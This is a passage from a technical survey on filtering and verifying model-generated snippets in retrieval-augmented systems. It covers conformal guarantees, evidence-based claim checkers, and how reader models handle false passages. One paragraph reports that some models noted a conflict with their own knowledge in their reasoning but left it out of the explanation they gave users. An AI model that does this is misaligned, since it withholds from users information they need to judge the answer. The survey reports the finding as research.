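The questions on which the two answers agreed were easier, but about half of the agreed answers didn't match the answer key. Some of these were probably correct answers in different words, but the mismatch rate is still too high to treat agreement as proof. The two answers are also far from independent, because they come from the same weights and the second follows a model-written passage that may already contain the mistake.

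Numbers seemed a likely source of such mistakes, so Chen, Qi and colleagues also had the system search whenever the agreed answer contained a number. This raised the share of searches to 78.1% but improved the score by only 0.1 points.

### A threshold with a guarantee

None of these scores specifies how high a threshold should be. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), sets it from examples. The system splits each response into single claims and gives each claim *c* a confidence score *s*(*c*), for instance the share of other samples that support it. People check the claims in *n* calibration responses. For each response, the system records the highest score of any false claim:

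$$r_i=\max_{c\text{ false in response }i}s(c)$$

If a response has no false claims, *r<sub>i</sub>* is below every possible score. To allow an error rate α, the system uses the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of these values as its threshold. It then deletes every claim in a new response that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 calibration responses and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

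The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof uses only symmetry. A false claim survives only if the new response's *r* is above the threshold. If the new response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new *r* is equally likely to take any position among the *n* + 1 values. It therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. Any later selection from the surviving claims, including one for diversity, preserves the guarantee, because a subset of true claims contains only true claims.

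Exchangeability fails if users start asking about other topics, or if the operator changes the model without new calibration. The guarantee is also an average over questions. A system could be right for 98% of responses about famous people and 50% of those about obscure ones and still reach 90% overall, if five in six questions were about famous people. Whether a claim counts as "true" depends on the judgment of the people who checked the calibration responses, so their mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

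The guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, but the filter then deletes many true claims. Suppose every response has nine true claims and one false one, and the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold for a 90% guarantee is then about 0.9, and the filter deletes about 90% of the true claims. A response with no claims left counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto used better scores and reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

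Repeated errors limit this filtering. If a claim's score is the share of samples that support it, a false claim that every sample repeats gets the maximum score. If more than one response in ten contains such a claim, the threshold for a 90% guarantee rises to the maximum, and the filter deletes every claim.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two of the weaknesses. Its method can adjust the guarantee to the type of question, and weaken it where a strict guarantee would delete too much. It also trains the scoring function so that the filter retains more claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments in which one claim depends on another. Its filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it.

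## Selection by checking against outside evidence

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a filter that uses only the model's own outputs will tend to keep the error. Text from another source can reveal it. For example, a model might always give £12 as the entry price of the Ellery Ferry Museum, while the museum's website lists entry as free.

According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a second pass over an answer is useful only to the extent that it has information the first pass lacked. A model that rereads its own answer draws on the same memory. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that the model may repeat the bias that caused the original mistake.

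In the 2022 dialogue experiment, a true snippet was about 2.6 times as likely to be selected as a false one, although the kernel did not measure truth. A filter with outside evidence can use it to measure truth, and how much more likely the filter is to select a true snippet than a false one depends on how well it finds and interprets that evidence.

### A claim-level filter, step by step

DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to check AI-written research reports, is among the most accurate recent checkers. A filter for snippets could use it as follows:

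1. **Split.** The system takes one sentence at a time, but reads the whole text first to find out what words such as "it" refer to. Other checkers split sentences further, into single facts.
2. **Search.** It writes several different queries, fetches documents through Google and has a language model summarise each one.
3. **Question.** It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
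4. **Judge.** If the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it labels the sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive. One bad part is enough to fail the whole sentence.
5. **Drop or repair.** The filter deletes a failed sentence or corrects it. DeepFact-Eval itself stops at the verdict.

For the claim "An adult ticket costs £12 and includes a boat trip", the search should find the museum's visitor page. A summary of that page might mention only opening hours and parking, but asking the follow-up question about prices would reveal that entry is free.

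Huang and colleagues compared checkers on 621 claims, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.

| Checker | Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
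| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.9% | 91.9% | Not reported |

About 60% of the claims were supported before filtering. Filtering with the GPT-5 version would raise that share to 88%, but it would also remove 8% of the supported claims. About a fifth of the unsupported claims still passed.

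SAFE checks claims against short search excerpts and tends to reject any that no excerpt states. GPT-Researcher is too lenient and accepts pages that are merely on the same topic.

The benchmark may overstate the accuracy of DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised the benchmark's labels over three rounds by reviewing the verdicts of AI checkers, and in two of those rounds the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval. On SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, two datasets that other researchers had labelled, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels.

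Checking 20 candidate claims at $1.16 each would cost about $23, so the full version is too expensive for ordinary conversation. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a much cheaper checker based on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only for groups that contain a claim it has low confidence in, and keeps short notes on the results for later claims. It averaged 3.1 searches per response, while older systems needed 16 to 107. But it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 36% on another. Without the training and the searches, the same model accepted about 89% on both.

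EAVer runs fewer searches by relying on its own confidence, which brings back part of the problem that outside evidence should solve. Its verdicts were right for 85% of the claims on which it had high confidence. The other 15% include false claims that it confidently judged to be true, and it may never search for evidence on those.

Another way to save money is to use two judges. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small natural language inference model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a document supports the claim, and a larger model judges the rest. This reduces computation but not the number of searches.

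### Dropping or repairing a claim

Deleting a claim can't introduce a new error, but it also removes whatever was true in the claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion with two kinds of repair on 916 answers a detector had flagged. They checked each claim against the document the answering model had received, so the test measures faithfulness to that document rather than truth.

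One answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The document mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while a rewrite kept the supported one, "She could face 15 years in prison." Substituting a sentence from the document also worked here, but in another answer it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a complaint about the menu.

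Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. All three models that judged the results flagged the least unsupported content after deletion, but their results varied widely on how much remained. One flagged unsupported content in 65% of the rewritten answers and another in 98%.

How much text is lost depends more on the checker's mistakes than on whether flagged claims are deleted or repaired. Of the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human annotations, 17% were unsupported. The checker flagged 86% of these, but only 40% of all the claims it flagged were unsupported. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the unsupported share to 4%, but would also remove 27% of the supported claims.

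Repair can also turn a true claim into a false one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer until the checker no longer refutes any of its claims. The first drafts contained 284 hallucinated claims. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker refuted, of which 49 were genuine errors. The other 27 came from correct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted and the system had rewritten. Evaluating only the first drafts would have missed these 27.

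The choice of checker can change the results more than any of these refinements. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared five checkers on the same AI-written texts, and the highest estimate of the share of unsupported citations was three to six times the lowest. The paper's system therefore uses a conformal threshold, which fixes the share of unsupported citations it catches whichever checker supplies the scores. With a poor checker, the system rejects more sound citations.

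### Choosing the best of five passages

A system can also use evidence to rank whole passages. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the measures from their CONNER framework. ChatGPT wrote five passages for each question, and the system kept the one with the highest score:

$$Q=\gamma_1 S_{\text{fact}}+\gamma_2 S_{\text{rel}}+\gamma_3 S_{\text{coh}}+\gamma_4 S_{\text{info}}$$

The terms measure factuality, relevance, coherence between sentences and informativeness, and the γ values are weights. Only the factuality term uses outside evidence.

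| | Helpfulness | Validity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage from ChatGPT | 0.146 | 43.5% |
| Best of five | 0.209 | 44.3% |

Helpfulness rose by 43%, but validity rose by only 0.8 points. If the test used the same 500 questions as the main comparison, the validity gain is about four more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

Helpfulness can improve without changing the reader's answer. If the reader's probability for the correct answer rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 50%, the reader still gives the wrong answer. Helpfulness also rises when the reader already answers correctly and its probability for that answer increases.

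The score was also a weak guide to the validity of answers based on generated passages. Of its four terms, only factuality correlated noticeably with validity, and that correlation was weak. Most of ChatGPT's passages were already supported, so the filter had few to reject. Where ChatGPT didn't know the answer, all five passages may have been wrong.

The informativeness score may have favoured false passages, because it is higher for text to which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Chicago" scores higher than "Washington" as the capital of the United States. They did not report results for ranking by factuality alone, which would have shown how much the evidence contributed.

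### Pairing generated passages with retrieved ones

COMBO looks for a retrieved passage that supports the same answer as a generated one, rather than scoring each generated passage on its own. In *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) assumed that retrieved passages are true but may be irrelevant, while generated passages are relevant but may be false. An answer supported by a passage of each kind is therefore probably both relevant and true.

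The first assumption comes from earlier work on Wikipedia. The second was tested on 100 generated passages, 94 of which contained a plausible answer to the question. About half of those answers were wrong.

A pair is compatible if both passages contain correct evidence for the question. For a generated passage *g* and a retrieved passage *r*, the compatibility score is

$$P(g\text{ and }r\text{ correct})=\underbrace{P(r\text{ correct})}_{\text{evidentiality}}\times\underbrace{P(g\text{ correct}\mid r\text{ correct})}_{\text{consistency}}$$

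where "correct" means "contains correct evidence". The retrieved passage comes first because a classifier can judge it by relevance alone. Nearly every generated passage looks relevant, so the classifier needs a reliable text to compare it with.

Each factor has its own classifier, but no dataset had the labels needed to train them. So Zhang and colleagues made approximate "silver" labels by adding and removing passages and recording whether a reader model's answer changed between right and wrong.

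| Passages given to the reader | Compatible pair | Conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved passages | Right | Right |
| All except *r* | Wrong | Wrong |
| All, plus *g* | Right | Wrong |
| All except *r*, plus *g* | Right | Wrong |

In both columns the reader fails without *r*, so *r* presumably contains the evidence. If the reader succeeds once *g* is added, *g* contains it too. If *g* misleads the reader even when *r* is present, the two conflict. These labels are based on one reader's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about the passages. Zhang and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that the trained classifiers had labelled 78% of them correctly as compatible, conflicting or lacking evidence.

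COMBO then matches ten generated passages with ten retrieved ones to maximize the total score. It passes all the pairs to the reader model, the most compatible first, without discarding any. The reader model learns in training to give more weight to the more compatible pairs. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Passages | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
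| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Both, unpaired | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Both, paired at random | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having both sources. On the first three datasets, COMBO's pairing scores an average of 1.3 points higher than leaving passages unpaired and 0.9 points higher than pairing them at random. Better classifiers would not add much, since scores rose by at most another 1.4 points when Zhang and colleagues used the answer key to form the pairs. Pairing keeps every false passage in the input, and they left the removal of incompatible pairs to future work.

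HotpotQA showed no gain. Some of its questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two people is younger, and a reader can answer correctly from two wrong birth dates if the younger person still has the later date.

COMBO did help when the sources disagreed. On the 1.6% of NQ questions with the most conflict, adding unpaired generated passages lowered the reader's score from 61.8 to 56.6. COMBO raised it to 61.0, still slightly below the score without any generated text.

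The first assumption also limits what COMBO can correct. If the retrieved passage is an outdated visitor guide and the generated one is right, COMBO is built to favour the guide. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises methods for resolving such conflicts in general because the source they favour is fixed before the question is given.

### Choosing between two answers

*Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question twice, once from memory and once with five retrieved passages, and explain each answer. The model then compares the two answers and their explanations and picks one.

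Models were not good at this choice without training, so Weng and colleagues trained them on examples. They had GPT-3.5 answer 11,756 questions in both ways and kept the 3,756, about a third, for which exactly one answer was right. Selection can only matter in such cases. The researchers also added answers to similar questions as extra wrong options and trained the models to prefer the right answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer, for 500 questions from each dataset, with no worked examples in the prompt.

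| Method | Mistral 7B, NQ | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, NQ | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 34.0 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 48.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 51.0 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 55.0 |
| Self-selection, untrained | 50.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Self-selection, trained | 53.6 | 67.0 | 46.2 | 66.0 |
| SURE | 47.6 | 61.6 | 52.0 | 63.8 |

Trained self-selection scored highest in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Llama 2 on NQ, SURE led by almost six points. SURE summarises the retrieved passages separately for each candidate answer and picks the answer with the most convincing summary, so it consults the evidence again when it chooses. Self-selection compares only the two answers and their explanations, so it can choose a false answer that has a confident explanation.

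Selection also accounts for only part of the gains. Training made Mistral better at writing answers from retrieved passages, so one of the two candidates had improved before the model chose between them.

Weng and colleagues examined 100 of the trained Mistral model's errors on TriviaQA. In 12 of them, one of the two answers was right but the model chose the other. In 51, neither the model's memory nor the passages contained enough information. The model was wrong on 33% of the questions, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while supplying the missing information could have raised it by up to 17. *Don't Pick a Winner* likewise reports that its method, which weighs the two sources separately for each question, brings no improvement on questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

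### Missing evidence

Searches for evidence often fail, especially on obscure subjects. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), AI agents checked references to court rulings, and 19.9% of the rulings they retrieved had either no page numbers or no usable text to check quotations against.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, measured how often outside evidence neither supports nor refutes a model's claims. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Wikipedia covered only 567 of 1,000 subjects drawn at random. In the articles on those 567 subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and did neither for 30.5%. A filter that keeps only supported claims would therefore delete about 25 unverified claims for every refuted one.

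A claim without supporting evidence may be true or false. As the links led further from Bush, the share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the share of refuted claims never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that evidence is scarcer for obscure subjects and that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about them. The figures don't establish the second conclusion, because a source can't refute a claim it doesn't address. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall rare facts less reliably, so the unverified claims probably contain more errors than the verified ones.

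An unverified claim needs a higher chance of being true to be included in a reply when an error could do more harm. A reply about a museum's history can include an unverified claim with a warning, but a reply about a drug dose should leave unverified claims out.

### Wrong and machine-written evidence

The wording of a search can favour pages that repeat an error. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes VeriScore, a checker that sends each claim to a search engine as the query. A query that contains "£12" favours pages that mention £12, including any that are wrong. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject's name, so the claims in the generated article could not affect which evidence the search found. Such a search is more neutral but can miss a page about a particular detail. DeepFact-Eval's varied queries are a compromise between the two methods.

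The evidence used to check a model's claims may itself come from another language model. Saeed and Razniewski examined Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, on the 1,000 subjects with the most edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims, compared with 0.8% of the claims that GPT-5-mini made from memory about the same subjects.

Evidence with an error rate of only 1.8% can still make a poor filter if it repeats the model's own errors. If a model gets 4% of its claims wrong and a machine-written page repeats half of those errors, the page could be wrong about only 2% of the claims, yet a filter that relied on it would let half of the model's errors through. Two pages copied from the same source also count as only one piece of evidence. Saeed and Razniewski limited their web searches to 133 chosen sites and blocked copies of Wikipedia, which reduces both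 risks but leaves more claims unverified.

### Whether to generate snippets at all

If a system must fetch evidence for every snippet it generates, it could give that evidence to the reader model and skip generating snippets. This is usually better for simple questions. One search for the museum's admission price finds the page that lists entry as free. Generating five snippets, splitting them into claims and checking each claim leads to the same page but takes much more computation.

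Generated text can still be useful as a search query. PAIRS searches with both the question and a passage written by the model. When it searched for every question, it did slightly better than ordinary RAG. The passage can help even if it is false. "An adult ticket costs £12" shares several words with a page about admission prices even if the price is wrong, and the system can discard the sentence once it has found the page. A wrong name is more harmful because it can lead the search to pages about another subject.

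Generation also helps when no single document contains the answer. Huang and colleagues note that the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a document or several papers. Suppose a visitor asks whether the museum became free before or after the new ferry opened. One page may say when the museum became free and another when the ferry opened. A model can write "Entry became free a year after the new ferry opened", and a checker can confirm each date separately, although no retriever could have returned that sentence. Lightweight checkers are weakest on these claims, as SAFE's recall of 41% suggests, so the system needs a thorough one.

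The results for COMBO also support generating passages. Adding unfiltered generated passages to retrieved ones raised exact match by 1.7 to 12.3 points, before any pairing of the two kinds of passage. That comparison gave the reader model twice as many passages, but Yu and colleagues also found a gain when they kept the number the same.

A sensible system would search with the question first and generate an answer only if the results don't contain one. If that search fails, a second search to check the generated claim may still succeed, because the claim contains names and details that the question lacked. This matters most in conversation, where the last remark may be only "That sounds fun, what else is there?", which gives a retriever almost nothing to match.

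## What the answering model does with true and false snippets

The reader model makes the last selection, after the filter has chosen which snippets to give it. It can ignore a true snippet, repeat a false one, or answer from memory. A false snippet that passes the filter therefore does no harm if the reader model rejects it, but the reader model can also pick the wrong snippet from a set with coverage, which makes that coverage useless.

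### When a generated and a retrieved passage disagree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, collected questions on which a retrieved passage and a generated passage led a model to different answers. For each question in NQ and TriviaQA, they took the top Wikipedia passage from a dense retriever and had a language model write a passage of about the same length. The same model then answered the question once with each passage. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one answer was correct. For GPT-4, that left 1,883 of 12,367 NQ questions. The model then answered the remaining questions with both passages in its prompt, in random order.

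The model had already answered correctly using one of the passages, so a perfect reader would score 100%. A reader that picked a passage at random would score about 50%.

| Model | NQ, generated passage correct | NQ, retrieved passage correct | TriviaQA, generated passage correct | TriviaQA, retrieved passage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% | 94.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% | 94.1% | 18.5% |
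| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% | 92.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% | 81.2% | 22.2% |

All four models usually gave the answer from the generated passage, whether or not that answer was correct. Across both groups of NQ questions, GPT-4 was right 61.5% of the time. It would have scored 59.5% by always following the generated passage, so reading both passages added only two percentage points.

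Adding generated passages can still raise average scores, as it did in the experiments with GenRead and COMBO. On these NQ questions, GPT-4 gained about 1,020 correct answers and lost about 630 when it received the generated passage along with the retrieved one. The net gain occurred because the generated passage was right more often than the retrieved one.

The preference for generated text was as strong as before when that text contradicted the model's answer from memory, so agreement with memory can't be the main cause. Tan and colleagues asked each question without any passage and kept those for which the answer from memory differed from both passages' answers. For GPT-3.5, the retrieved passage was right on 457 of these NQ questions. The model gave the generated passage's answer to 67.8% of the 457, the retrieved passage's answer to 12.9%, and its own earlier answer to 0.9%. The models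 also favoured passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own.

Similarity to the question is a more likely cause of the model's preference for generated passages. On the TriviaQA questions for which the generated passage was wrong, it still had about twice as much word overlap with the question as the retrieved one (0.37 against 0.18, where 1 means identical vocabulary). The preference was stronger when this gap was larger. This is only a correlation, and the researchers could not directly test whether similarity causes the preference, because they struggled to make a model write a passage that answered a question without resembling it.

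Retrieved chunks are often incomplete, so the researchers tested whether completeness contributed to the preference for generated passages. When they let the model write at length and cut its text to the size of a retrieved chunk, the preference weakened. On NQ questions with a correct retrieved passage, GPT-3.5 followed complete generated passages about seven times as often as retrieved ones, and truncated passages just under three times as often. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell only from 4.5 to 3.6. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of in the middle made little difference, so the missing content mattered more than the broken sentences.

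Better retrieval did not remove the preference either. Llama 2 7B followed the generated passage 2.7 times as often as the retrieved one, even when people had marked the retrieved passage as containing the answer.

When a false snippet ranks highly during selection because it resembles the question, the reader model may favor it over other snippets for the same reason.

### False passages and newer models

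That experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. More recent experiments show that a false passage can easily mislead a current model, but they have mostly given models a single false source, so they don't measure whether current models still prefer generated text to retrieved text.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most popular third of the subjects, so the effect was not limited to obscure answers the models may not have known.

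Models followed the false sentence somewhat less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. In that case, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the popular ones.

Instructions had a larger effect. All five models followed the sentence nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. The stricter instruction can prevent correct answers when retrieval fails. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer only from the supplied text and received three true but irrelevant passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could have answered many of the questions without the passages.

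Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the seeming conflict between older results on how readily models accept false text to how researchers made the passages. In one experiment, they replaced a name in a real passage, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In another, a model wrote fluent evidence for a false answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. Replacing a name leaves other details that still fit the original, which can expose the error. A false generated snippet is usually consistent throughout, so it resembles the passages that models accepted most often.

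In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions they knew how to answer. Each model had answered all 86 questions, on health, psychology and economics, correctly at least 80% of the time. The models then received a document, written by a language model, that supported the most plausible wrong option, and in most cases they chose that option. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with what the model knew. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to give the right answer.

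A model could find its own errors especially persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was either the model's own most common mistake on that problem or another wrong answer about equally far from the correct one. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answer 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63–66% of the time. If the same is true of passages, a false snippet is most likely to mislead the reader model when that model also wrote it.

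On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong suggestion when asked to judge it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. This is a reason to check snippets in a separate step rather than rely on the reader model to notice errors while it writes. The rates could be lower for snippets, though, because passages of text differ from single answers to formal problems.

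*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse that preference. A false claim in five snippets may therefore persuade a model that would reject it in one, so removing near-copies has a benefit that the factual share doesn't measure. Removing them also takes the advantage of repetition away from true claims.

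### When better selection improves the answer

Selection also removes snippets that are true but useless. *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (Li and Ouyang, 2024) measures how much this helps by simulating selectors of varying quality on data in which people had marked the sentences needed for each response. Each simulated selector kept each useful sentence with one probability and each distracting sentence with another, and Li and Ouyang tested hundreds of combinations of the two probabilities.

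The table shows the two extremes and a test without any outside text. The score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 1.

| Data and model | No text | All sentences | Useful sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |
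| Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, Mistral 7B | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.268 |

The difference between the last two columns is the most a selector can add if the search has found everything. For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, the difference is only 0.048, although just one sentence in fifteen was useful. Mistral 7B did worse with all the sentences than with none, and perfect selection quadrupled its score.

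For the stronger models, the score depended mainly on how many useful sentences were present, and a selector can only lower that number. A selector that keeps each necessary sentence 90% of the time keeps both of two necessary sentences only 81% of the time. When many useful sentences were missing, removing distractors sometimes lowered GPT-4o-mini's score further.

Mistakes in the labels can also make selection harmful. In another simulation, Li and Ouyang relabelled one useful sentence per question as a distractor. GPT-4o-mini then did worse with a selector that followed the new labels perfectly than with no selection.

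The distracting sentences in these results were irrelevant, not false, so the results don't justify giving a strong reader every generated snippet. A reader can detect an irrelevant sentence by comparing it with the question, but a false snippet may fit the question. In most of Tan and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 followed the wrong generated passage even though it had also been given the right answer. Coverage is therefore enough for a strong reader if the other snippets are off topic, but not if they contain false answers to the same question.

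Small changes in the average score can also hide larger changes in individual answers. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions together with explanations that a model had written itself. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.5%. The added text corrected its answer in 5.9% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 3.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.3%, and inserting only blank space lowered it more, to 46.3%. An experiment on selection should therefore count answers gained and lost, and include a control with uninformative text.

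### Why memory can override a passage

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and contradict a correct passage. Two studies of Llama models trace this to particular attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of a model's stored knowledge.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) compared responses that were faithful to retrieved text with responses that weren't. For each attention head, they measured the similarity in meaning between the context it attended to and the word the model was producing. For each feed-forward layer, they measured how much the layer changed the model's predictions for the next word. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher average similarity scores in the faithful responses. The heads most closely associated with faithfulness tended to be copying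 heads, which carry words forward from earlier text. The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more in the unfaithful responses.

In 77.5% of the unfaithful cases examined, the model's attention heads attended to the relevant part of the passage, but the model lost the information later in the computation.

To test whether these components cause the errors, the researchers replaced the attention pattern of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Faithful responses were less probable after either change than after the same change to neighbouring components. This is evidence that the components help cause the errors, but such large changes don't show how much the components contribute to ordinary errors.

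ReDeEP combines the two measurements into a score for detecting unfaithful text:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\sum_{\text{late layers}}P-\beta\sum_{\text{copying heads}}E$$

*P* is a layer's effect on the predictions, *E* is a head's similarity score, and α and β are fitted weights. The best version reached an AUROC of 74.6% for Llama 2 7B on one dataset, compared with 72.9% for the best existing method. A companion method, AARF, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward layers whenever the score passes a threshold. GPT-4o compared the results with those of the unmodified models, and Sun, Zang and colleagues report that AARF reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

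Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, went further and switched off eight feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of Llama 3 8B. If *x* is a layer's input, *K* and *V* are its weights and σ is its activation function, the modified output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\big(\lambda\,\sigma(Kx)\big)^{\top}V$$

Setting λ to 1 leaves the layer unchanged. They set it to 0, which removes the layer's contribution. They picked layers that were more active for answers that conflicted with the evidence. The model had originally given those answers without seeing the evidence, so the difference in activity may partly reflect wrong memories rather than a tendency to ignore passages.

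After the layers were switched off, the model was trained to prefer answers based on the supplied text. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for which the model's memory was wrong and the supplied text was right.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Agreement with the passage | Agreement with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8% | 6.8% |
| Layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
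| Training, layers on | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Layers off and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either step alone produced most of the improvement. Compared with training alone, combining training with switching off the layers reduced agreement with memory by a further 0.8 points and hardly changed agreement with the passage. When the researchers switched off ten or more layers, agreement with the passage fell sharply, so those layers evidently do more than supply stored facts.

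The same modification makes a model easier to mislead. On ConFiQA, whose passages contradict real facts, the unmodified model agreed with the passage on 26.2% of the simple questions. After both steps, it agreed with the passage on 81.2%, and the share of answers that agreed with its memory fell from 38.5% to 3.7%. Huang, Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because they measure faithfulness to the passage. In a system that uses generated snippets without checking them, the modification would remove one of the few remaining defences against false ones.

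It is also uncertain whether such changes would work reliably in other situations. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads that usually favour the supplied text can start to favour memory, and vice versa, when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

### A response built on five snippets

The reader's behaviour determines how much a given factual share is worth. Suppose a system draws five snippets from a pool that is 83% factual, the share Majumder and colleagues reported after selection, and the reader uses all of them. Their own system used one snippet per reply, but many systems put several in the prompt. If the snippets are independent, the probability that all five are true is

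$$0.83^5\approx 0.39$$

About three in five responses would therefore be based on at least one false snippet. For a 90% chance that all five snippets are true, 97.9% of the pool would have to be factual, about the level that raters found for the Yelp reviews.

Snippets about the same subject are rarely independent. All five would be true 83% of the time if their errors always occurred together, but only 15% of the time if the errors never did. In a plausible case between these limits, 98% of snippets are factual for the half of the subjects that the model handles well, and 68% are factual for the rest. The average is still 83%, and all five snippets are true in 52% of cases.

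A snippet can also be false in a detail that the response doesn't use. Let *u* be the probability that a false snippet's error affects the part the reader uses. With independent snippets and a factual share *q*, the probability that the response repeats no error is

$$\big(1-(1-q)\,u\big)^5$$

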